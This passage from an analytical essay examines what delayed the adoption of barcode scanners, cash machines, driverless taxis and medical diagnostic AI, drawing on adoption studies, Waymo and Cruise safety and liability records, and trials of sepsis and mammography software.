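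Manufacturers seem to have gained customers from the code rather than efficiency. Their employment rose by about 10% in the year they registered, compared with similar firms that did not, and by another 10% over the next two years, while their productivity hardly changed. Basker and Simcoe think it equally likely that the orders came first, and that firms registered because big retailers had placed them. In either case, the code had become a condition of selling to those retailers. Kmart required a barcode on every item from its clothing suppliers from 1983, and Walmart did the same from 1987. Registrations clustered in 1983, around the time general merchandise suppliers took up the code. A buyer that large could end the standoff for its own suppliers by requiring the code, without waiting for 8,000 other shops.

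### What a cash machine needed

American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s. A bank could do this without anyone else's agreement, but the machine needed supporting systems. A card identified the account, and a PIN replaced the teller's signature check. The machine also needed access to the account balance. Early cash dispensers worked offline or updated the bank's records in batches, so customers could withdraw more than their accounts held. This was a serious problem for savings banks, whose regulators restricted overdrafts, so they needed a live link to the central records. To serve other banks' customers, a machine had to send each request to the right bank, and the banks had to settle the payments between them.

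In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 made banks bear most of the loss when a thief used a customer's card. A customer who reported a lost card within two business days of noticing could lose at most $50, and one who took longer could usually lose no more than $500. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, partly credits consumer protection for the success of cash machines. But banks had been installing the machines for years before Congress passed the law, so they did not need a federal rule on fraud to begin. The rule may have mattered more for persuading cautious customers to use the machines.

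For one bank acting alone, the value of the machines depended on how many places it could put them. Saloner and Shepard (1995), in *Adoption of Technologies with Network Effects*, studied when banks first adopted cash machines between 1972 and 1979. In their model, a customer's benefit is a + b(m), where a is the benefit that does not depend on the number of places and b(m) rises with m, the number of places where the customer can get cash. A bank with n customers that can capture a share λ of this benefit, for instance through fees, gains

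λ × n × [a + b(m)].

More customers and more locations should therefore both bring adoption forward. Saloner and Shepard measured customers by the value of a bank's deposits and locations by the number of its branches. Banks with more of either adopted sooner, and branches had the larger effect. The number of branches is an imperfect measure of locations, since a bank with many branches also had many tellers whose time a machine could save. Still, the result suggests that part of the network effect lay within individual banks. A bank with fifty branches could give its customers fifty places to get cash without any other bank's agreement.

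### Sharing machines between banks

Small banks could get around this by joining shared networks. The nine largest banks in Connecticut, which had more than 400 machines between them, founded the network Yankee 24 in 1983. It began operating in July 1984 and had 127 members and 789 machines by the end of 1986. In February 1987 its managers opened it to banks in the other five New England states. By April 1991 it had more than 700 members, about 500 of them active, and more than 4,000 machines.

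Much of that apparent surge came from admitting new states, and some banks joined with machines they already owned. The numbers measure how quickly banks agreed to share machines rather than how quickly they bought them.

McAndrews and Kauffman (1993), in *Network Externalities and Shared Electronic Banking Network Adoption*, followed 242 banks in states newly admitted to the Yankee 24 cash machine network. About 47% of the banks joined. A bank's own number of branches no longer clearly affected how soon it joined, but each additional branch among all the banks in its area raised the rate of joining by about 1.2%. Together with Saloner and Shepard's result for the 1970s, this is good evidence that sharing moved the network effect from the individual bank to the whole market. Banks also joined faster when the entry fee was low, and Yankee 24 cut its fee from $5,000 to $50 in 1988.

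McAndrews and Kauffman's evidence of a bandwagon is less convincing. Banks joined more slowly where members already held a larger share of local deposits, which they take to mean that most banks had expected the network to succeed and had rushed to join early. But their theory could also have explained banks joining faster in those places, if banks had held back until others joined, so only finding no effect would have counted against it. The banks still outside the network may also have been the ones with the least to gain from joining. McAndrews and Kauffman repeated the test with membership measured across each state, which deals with part of this objection.

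The spread of cash machines accelerated again in the mid-1990s, for a clearer reason. The machines, cards and networks had existed for years, but until 1996 the large national networks did not let a machine's owner charge other banks' customers directly. Once owners could, they installed machines much faster. Knittel and Stango (2003) found that customers then valued their bank accounts less, because using their cards at other banks' machines cost more, while banks with many machines benefited. Knittel and Stango later found that in many cases the extra machines fully made up for the higher fees.

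### More machines and about as many tellers

The number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of bank tellers rose slightly, from 500,000 to 527,000. These figures come from the blog Econlife (2015), which took them from a chart by the economist James Bessen. In the article that contained the chart, *Toil and Technology*, Bessen (2015) explained that the machines made branches cheaper to run. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004, but banks opened 43% more urban branches to compete for customers. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time selling the bank's other services.

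By Bessen's numbers, new branches replaced most of the lost teller work. If each branch had 35% fewer tellers and there were 43% more branches, the number of urban tellers would have fallen by about 7%. Cash machines were only one reason for the new branches, because in those decades the states and then Congress also removed many of the legal limits on where banks could open them.

The number of tellers has dropped steeply since 2010, when there were about 600,000, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. The essayist David Oks, whose argument Fortune (2026) reports, blames mobile banking. Fortune puts the start of the decline in the early 2000s, while the trade site DZone, writing about the same essay, puts it in the 2010s, which fits the Michigan figure better. Cash machines took over one task inside the branch, whereas phones removed much of the reason to visit. Mobile banking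 also had complements, including the Check 21 Act of 2003, which Brookings credits with helping customers to deposit cheques by phone. The number of tellers is a poor guide to how widely people used cash machines, since it barely moved while the number of machines grew almost sixfold.

### How much of the wait was habit?

Scanners required little of shoppers, who still handed their goods to a cashier. Some consumer groups objected when shops stopped putting a price on every item, but shoppers didn't have to learn to use anything. Even so, only 8% of grocery stores had scanners ten years after the first sale. Coordination and the cost of equipment can evidently cause a long delay even when customers' habits contribute little to it. The dates also roughly separate those two causes. Until the late 1970s many products had no code, so a shop had good reason to wait for manufacturers to add them.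 After 1980 nearly all products had codes, and the remaining delay had more to do with the price of the system and the age of the store.

Cash machines asked much more of customers, who had to trust a machine with their money and remember a number. AT&T's subscribers had to learn to dial once their exchange changed over, whereas a bank's customers could keep going to the counter. Habit could therefore have held cash machines back for longer, but it is hard to find in the data. Suppose that only a share u of customers are willing to use a machine. The bank's gain becomes

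λ × n × u × [a + b(m)].

When banks share their machines, m rises, and when customers get used to the machines, u rises. Either increase makes a machine more worthwhile, so the dates when banks bought their machines do not show whether m or u changed.

Comparing banks in the same year partly avoids the problem. Customers of a bank with fifty branches were probably about as willing to use a machine as those of a bank with five, so a difference in when the two banks adopted is evidence about the effect of locations, which makes the findings on branches useful. But the gradual rise in customers' willingness, u, affected all banks at once, so these studies capture it only as part of the general trend over time. Saloner and Shepard include such a trend in their model and interpret it as technical progress. McAndrews and Kauffman also found that the rate of joining rose over time, after controlling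 for everything else they measured, and attributed the rise to better technology. Customers slowly getting used to the machines would have produced the same trend.

The surge after 1996 is more informative, because the change in fees made machines less attractive to many customers and more attractive to owners. The number of machines rose anyway, so customers' reluctance cannot have been the main limit by then. But people had had about twenty years to get used to cash machines, so the surge provides little evidence about the 1970s.

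Separating the two causes requires a change in the network that has nothing to do with local customers. Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran (2003) looked for one in the automated clearinghouse, an electronic system that American banks use for payments such as wages and regular bills. Some banks had small branches in a region but made their decisions elsewhere. When such a bank adopted the system, the local network grew for reasons unrelated to local customers' habits, so any response by other local banks was more likely to be a true network effect. Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran built a model on this and similar evidence to estimate customers' adoption separately from banks' adoption.

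*Network Externalities and Technology Adoption*, by Gowrisankaran and Stavins, studied the same system and found significant network effects, even though banks seemed to have few unrecoverable costs when they joined. It traced a large part of those effects to information problems. Some banks that seemed to be waiting for others to join may therefore not have known enough about the service to want it.

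## Driverless taxis: permits, insurance and who pays after a crash

Unlike with cash-card theft, Congress has not decided who pays when a car crashes with nobody driving. For most of the long wait for driverless taxis, the cars could not yet drive safely alone, and the history of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, suggests that this caused more of the delay than the legal uncertainty people often blame. The threat of lawsuits gave companies a reason to keep a person at the wheel until the cars could drive safely without one.

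### From test drives to paid rides

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and by 2012 it claimed more than 300,000 test miles without an accident. *Are Automated Vehicles Safer than Manually Driven Cars?* (2019) compares this with about 165,000 miles between accidents for a human driver. At that rate, a human driver would average 1.8 accidents in 300,000 miles and have about a 16% chance (e^−1.8) of having none, so Google's claim was weaker than it sounded. Google's cars also had a person ready to take over, so the record measured the car and the person together.

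In 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone in a Google car on public streets in Austin, Texas. In 2020 Waymo opened rides without a safety driver to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. The table shows how use grew after that. The mileage figures come from Waymo's reports and from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars. Most of the ride figures come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* and the forecasting site FutureSearch.

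| Date | Driverless miles so far | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 65,000 since January 2019 | |
| Early 2023 | 1 million | 10,000 (in May) |
| Mid-2024 | 25 million | |
| April 2025 | | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | 200 million | More than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 221 million in five areas | 500,000 |
| June 2026 | More than 270 million | |
| November 2026 | | "Over half a million" |

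Waymo (2025) had aimed for a million rides a week by the end of 2026. By November, it had not raised its public figure for weekly rides in eight months, although FutureSearch estimated the true number at between 550,000 and 700,000. The company operated in 15 American cities in October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). By late November, its cars were driving about six million miles a week without a driver, roughly one ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive.

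### Who pays when nobody is driving

After an ordinary crash, the injured person usually claims that a driver was negligent. That means proving that the driver took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused the injury. The driver's insurer normally pays. A robotaxi has no driver to blame, because the passenger chooses only the destination. A doctor who uses an AI system, by contrast, decides whether to accept its advice.

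The injured person's claim is then against a company instead of a driver. It can allege that the operator was negligent, for example by neglecting the brakes or sending the car out in weather it could not handle. It can also rest on product liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company was careful. But software defects are hard to prove. In many American states the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. For a driving system, this could mean paying engineers to study its code and sensor records, which would cost far more than repairing a dented door.

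Negligence claims and product claims can also involve different standards. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, a crash that the British law firm Weightmans discusses as an example of what insurers must now plan for. The standard in a negligence claim might be a careful human driver, while in a product claim it might be better software that Waymo could have written, which might have stopped sooner than any human.

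A company that owns the cars, runs the software and holds the insurance will probably face all these claims. It can settle with the injured person first and argue with its suppliers later about whether a sensor or the software failed. It can also insure itself, paying ordinary claims from its own funds and buying cover only for very large losses. Insurance Business' *Google joins line up of London robotaxi launches* quotes one insurance specialist who expected Google to consider self-insurance because insurers might be too slow or too expensive.

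### What the claims and crash records show

Insurers set prices from past claims, but a new kind of driver has no claims history. Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, therefore compared Waymo's liability claims, in which someone else seeks payment from Waymo, with those of human drivers. Their first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles and the second 25.3 million, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The figures for human drivers came from Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, adjusted for location.

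Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re* gives the number of claims in the second study, and Waymo (2024) gives the comparison with newer cars with features such as automatic braking. The expected numbers below are calculated from the reported reductions.

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | About 75 | 88% | 86% |
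| Bodily injury | 2 | About 25 | 92% | 90% |

Two injury claims are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. If claims arrive independently, a count of two is consistent with a true average between 0.2 and 7.2. If the human rate is also exactly right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

Claims are a useful measure because they partly reflect who was at fault and include minor damage that police never record. But people can file them long after a crash, and they may be more willing to claim against a rich company than against an ordinary driver, which would make Waymo's cars look less safe than they are. Waymo also took part in the study of its own cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*, published in June 2026, still relied on these two studies for its evidence on claims.

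The later evidence is based on crashes, regardless of who caused them. In September 2026 Waymo reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 270 million miles in five areas, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. Waymo also reported 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, though from much smaller numbers. Its figures through March imply about three such crashes, compared with 50 for human drivers.

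These results are strong evidence about injuries on city streets that Waymo has mapped. They provide less evidence about freeways, because Waymo's published method uses human crash rates on surface streets. Quartz (2026) also notes the restriction to mapped urban roads.

Death rates are even harder to judge. American drivers have about 1.2 fatalities per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. This distance is n = 3/r, which comes from solving e^(−rn) = 0.05, where r is the human rate. Waymo has driven that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles. Any death raises the distance needed, even if the driverless car was not to blame.

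### Why taxis came before private cars

At the claim rates in the second Swiss Re study, six million miles a week would produce about 110 property claims and 25 injury claims a year. If claims are independent, the number of injury claims would usually fall within about five of the average, so Waymo could budget for them. The owner of a single such car driven 12,000 miles a year would have about one chance in a thousand of facing an injury claim in a given year, but that claim could ruin them, so they would need insurance.

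Control is a better explanation than predictable claims for why taxis came first, since a carmaker that sold a million driverless cars could also predict its total claims. A fleet company chooses the streets, hours and weather its cars drive in, cleans the sensors, installs the updates and can call every car off the road. It also earns money from each mile that exposes it to a claim. A carmaker is paid at the sale and might then be liable for crashes for fifteen years, including crashes after a third owner skipped repairs. Allianz's *Why Your Next Car Won't Drive Itself* adds that a private car must be ready for any situation anywhere, while a fleet can stay where conditions are more predictable.

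With private cars, people can also dispute whether the person or the system was driving. A carmaker can reduce these problems by limiting where the system works. In 2022, Mercedes-Benz introduced a system in Germany that worked only in slow motorway traffic, and said it would accept responsibility while the system was driving.

*The future of safe and sustainable mobility*, from the insurer Allianz, argues that liability should stay with the vehicle's owner and that an insurer should pay victims quickly and investigate the cause. Allianz has an interest in this arrangement because it sells policies to vehicle owners, but Germany already uses it. When German lawmakers changed the law for automated cars in 2017 and 2021, they kept strict liability, under which the person or company that keeps a car pays for the harm it causes without proof of fault. The choice of who is liable matters most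 for private cars, since a robotaxi company both owns and operates its vehicles.

Unlike separate human drivers, all the cars in a fleet can make the same mistake because of one faulty update, and the claims are then no longer independent. Insurance Business calls this accumulation. An insurer can learn little from an ordinary year's claims about how bad such an event could be.

### A named company in Britain, permits in America

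Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its maker or software developer, takes responsibility for how it drives, so a responsible company is identified before any crash happens. The required safety standard must be at least that of careful and competent human drivers. When nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator has further duties. Withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured.

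Weightmans' *Waymo's London entry* describes the British system as moving liability from drivers to software developers and manufacturers. That is roughly where the cost should end up, but an injured person does not have to pursue those companies or prove a defect in the software. Under an earlier law from 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

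In the United States, the federal government oversees vehicle safety and can require recalls, while the states decide whether a car may drive without a person. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public use. A company must show that it could pay a $5 million court judgment through insurance, a bond or its own money. It also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Courts, rather than either agency, decide who is liable after a crash, and they apply ordinary state law. Arizona asked companies for far less than California did. Texas passed a law in 2017 that treated the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic rules.

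Waymo was carrying hundreds of thousands of passengers a week in America while still preparing to open in London, even though Britain had clearer rules on liability. This suggests that unclear liability was not the main obstacle, but it is only one comparison, and an American company had other reasons to start at home. Britain also planned to bring most of its Act into force only in 2027, with pilot services allowed earlier. Still, American companies evidently did not need a law like Britain's before they could begin.

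### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2 a car driven by a person hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

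Cruise employees met the DMV the next day. The DMV later said the employees had shown it the video only up to the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use because it considered the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented their safety.

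Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars to fix the software. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. It reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million, so no court had to decide whether the software was defective. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

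The software fault was much easier to correct than the loss of trust. A regulator that relies on companies' own crash data cannot easily supervise a company that leaves out the worst part of a crash. But Cruise's cars also seem to have been less capable than Waymo's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports 14.1 crashes per million driverless miles in San Francisco for Waymo, against 58.6 for Cruise's pilot and 63.9 for its wider service. These rates imply only 14 crashes for Waymo and 44 for Cruise, many of them perhaps minor or other drivers' fault. The companies may also have driven at different times and on different streets. Both worked under the same permit system, so the rules alone cannot explain why one company expanded and the other closed.

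### Was it the law or the car?

The best evidence on the early years comes from Arizona. Waymo was already testing cars there without anyone at the wheel in 2017, so state law did not prevent it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company's own report, covers 6.1 million automated miles around Phoenix in 2019 and most of 2020. Yet Waymo kept a safety driver for about 99% of those miles, and only 65,000 were driverless.

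Fear of lawsuits, which is also a legal cause, could explain some of that caution. Companies had another reason to be careful after March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, even though it had a safety driver, and the state suspended Uber's tests. But liability is expensive mainly for cars that crash, so it made companies wait for better cars, whereas a missing permit can hold back a car that is ready.

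Permits caused some delay. Waymo began driving employees around San Francisco without a safety driver in March 2022 and received permission for paid driverless rides there in August 2023. The permit therefore delayed paid rides by at most about 17 months, and probably less, because the company was still improving the cars. In July 2026 Waymo was about to start driverless trips for employees in San Diego. California approved its expansion there in mid-August, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in the city could ride from October 14. In places that do not allow driverless taxis, the law can be the only obstacle. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that the company can sometimes go from mapping a city to paid rides in a few months, but takes much longer where there are no rules.

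The cars also still have limits. People must first drive through a new city to make detailed maps. Waymo was starting this work in Munich when it set a target of late 2027 for opening to the public there, according to Just Auto. Storms stopped its Bay Area service for about two days in November 2026. Remote staff help when a car's software cannot determine what to do. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that California's records for July to September show 161,824 stops for such help. That is about one every 200 miles. The rate had not changed from the previous quarter, so the need for help was growing with the fleet.

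Waymo's freeway service shows how easily legal and technical causes get confused. On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. The company halted freeway rides for more than two months and recalled nearly 4,000 cars. In November three cars entered another closed construction area near San Francisco, and in a separate incident a car appeared to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV then barred Waymo from California's freeways until it could show it had corrected the problem. To a passenger, a regulator ended the service, but the regulator was responding to something the cars could not do reliably. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in the other states, where California's order did not apply.

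Cost is a third cause, and it can be mistaken for either of the others. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, along with other businesses, took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $2.05 billion. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles had no passenger aboard. Losses on this scale might slow a company's expansion even if its cars drove perfectly and it had every permit.

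### What the wait produced

The slow expansion gave regulators and researchers time to collect evidence, and rules required companies to supply much of it. Since 2021 a federal order has required them to report crashes involving automated driving. California also publishes quarterly data on miles, collisions and remote help, and outsiders know about the stops and empty miles from this data. The state counts any contact, however slight, as a collision. Hubbard reports that Waymo had 201 collisions there from July to September 2026, down from 291 in the previous quarter, even though its cars drove 18% farther.

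The permits also allowed a more limited response in 2026, when California let Waymo keep operating on city streets, than in 2023, when it took Cruise's driverless cars off the road entirely. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that no one was hurt in the November construction-zone incident and that the cars hit nothing. Regulators had therefore found a dangerous fault before it injured anyone there, while the fleet was still small.

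Waymo's recall in June, described in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, did not fix the fault. Five months later, the company had to recall its cars again for entering closed freeway lanes. Another recall the same week covered cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that 4,488 cars were affected, the whole fleet.

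## AI in medical diagnosis: hospital data, payment codes and responsibility

Doctors make the final decision when using most medical AI. The first exception in the United States was IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised clinics to use its results without a doctor looking at the pictures. Five years later, very few Americans with diabetes had taken the test.

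A model that reads images well in a study needs several complements before a clinic can use it every day. A regulator has to allow it onto the market, and technicians have to connect it to cameras and patient records. Each hospital should check that the model works on its own patients, who may differ from those in the study. Doctors need a billing code to charge insurers for it. Staff need a point in their routine to use the result, and someone has to be responsible for mistakes.

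### An eye test at the family doctor's

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Regular screening prevents 95% of this vision loss, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. But eye specialists are scarce, doctors do not always refer patients to them, and some patients never go. With IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, a clinic's own staff photograph the retina during an ordinary visit, and the software reports whether the patient needs to see a specialist.

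The FDA based its decision on *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, a study of 900 people with diabetes that compared the software's results with those of expert graders who had more detailed images. The software detected 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity). About 24% of the participants had more than mild disease, so roughly three of every four positive results would have been correct.

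The researchers finished this trial in 2017, but arranging payment took several more years. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes the steps. In 2020 the American Diabetes Association's standards of care supported this kind of test for the first time. The organisation that sets quality measures for American health plans also agreed to count it as an eye examination. In 2021 the test got its own billing code, 92229, in the list American doctors use to charge insurers.

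Fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had AI screening for diabetic eye disease between 2019 and 2023, according to an analysis cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. The screening had no payment code of its own for the first two of those five years, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the code helped. Insurance claims also show low use. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* searched 11 billion claims for codes created specifically for medical AI. The FDA had approved more than 500 AI devices, but by mid-2023 only those for coronary artery disease and diabetic eye disease had more than 10,000 claims. Claims data omit any AI that hospitals use without billing for it separately, but this is less of a problem for measuring eye screening, which has its own code.

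A simple calculation shows why a billing code might help some clinics and not others. Suppose the camera, software and training cost a clinic F dollars a year, an insurer pays p for each test, and staff time costs v per test. With n tests a year, the clinic gains

n(p − v) − F.

With invented values of $12,000 for the yearly fixed cost (F), $50 for the payment per test (p) and $10 for the variable cost per test (v), the clinic breaks even at 300 tests a year. It gains $8,000 with 500 tests and loses $4,000 with 200. If insurers pay nothing, every test adds to the loss. A payment code can therefore make the test worthwhile for a large practice and leave a small one waiting, as AT&T's small towns waited for dial telephones.

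The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. If each tested 300 patients a year, they would reach about 300,000 people, or about 1% of the more than 30 million Americans with diagnosed diabetes. Installing the system is not enough to make its use routine. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* examines what else clinics needed, and notes that the software sends its result directly to the patient's electronic record, so staff don't have to enter it by hand.

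Uncertainty about who is liable for mistakes seems to have mattered less. The test's maker accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional, yet use stayed low. The test seems to help patients where clinics offer it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which the test led more young people to complete both screening and follow-up. The maker's staff took part in that study.

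### A sepsis alarm that spread before outsiders tested it

Epic Systems had a much easier route into hospitals because it already supplied electronic records to 56% of American hospitals and health systems. Its sepsis model could therefore use patient data without a new connection. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. It released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

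Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. This measure, called the area under the curve (AUC), would be 0.5 for random guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

At the alert level studied, the model flagged 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients. Doctors had already begun treating many of the patients it flagged. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics.

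The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the difference in accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing records, which vary between hospitals, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will notice sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan researchers excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened.

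Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's objection that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alarms. This is a reasonable objection to the number of alerts, but a higher threshold would also miss more sepsis cases. It would not change the AUC of 0.63, which covers all thresholds.

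*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests elsewhere gave results from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals covering more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The researchers suggest this is because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very ill.

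Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals could adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, after each had adjusted it. The third column gives the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and the fourth gives the share of flagged patients who had sepsis.

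| Health system | AUC | Score needed | Correct alerts | Sepsis that began in the emergency department | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% | 20% |

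The new version did better than the old one at all four health systems. It was most accurate where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, which fits earlier evidence that sepsis is harder to predict in patients who develop it later in their stay. Four systems are too few to tell whether this explains the difference, since Michigan and Oregon also treated more complicated cases. But the third column alone is a good reason to test locally, because Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37.

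The last column shows that a model can depend on how quickly a laboratory works. Epic advised against using first-hour scores for patients without a blood count, because those scores were unreliable. At Michigan this left 30% of sepsis cases without a usable score before the sepsis began. A hospital may therefore need faster blood tests before it can get much from the model.

False alarms remained common after this work. For every 1,000 Michigan patients in the analysis, about 41 developed sepsis. The model flagged 25 of them, along with about 163 patients who did not have it. To catch sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

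By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. Because Epic was already connected to hospital records, health systems could install the first version without a delay that might have given them time to find its faults.

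### Breast screening designed around the software

The best evidence that medical AI can help comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish trial in which researchers added AI software and also changed the screening routine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening.

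Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the new routine in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The hospital's image system sorted the examinations into separate worklists and flagged the riskiest 1%. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher, but radiologists looked at the images without the marks first. They knew the risk score throughout, which the researchers hoped would make them more careful with high-risk images and less likely to call healthy women back.

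The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last screening.

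| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The result for interval cancers is less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer of them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial shows that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

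The AI group had 68 cancers that had not spread beyond where they began, compared with 45 in the other group. Some of these additional cancers might never have harmed the women who had them, but about half of the increase was in high-grade cancers, which are more worrying. Later rounds of screening should show whether finding more cancers early leads to fewer serious ones.

The software could have saved far more work if radiologists had not had to read every image. Among the first 80,000 women, 30,464 in the AI group had scores from 1 to 7, and radiologists found only six cancers among them. Skipping those examinations would have cut total readings by about 81% instead of 44%, but could have missed up to six of the 244 cancers found in the AI group. Lång and colleagues had a radiologist read every examination partly because the law was unclear about software reading alone. They also thought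 the radiologists' judgement had helped limit false alarms.

MASAI did not test the software with the usual double-reading routine, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from changing the routine. Experience elsewhere suggests the routine matters. Older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms increased false alarms, although it was also less accurate than newer software. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check every finding.

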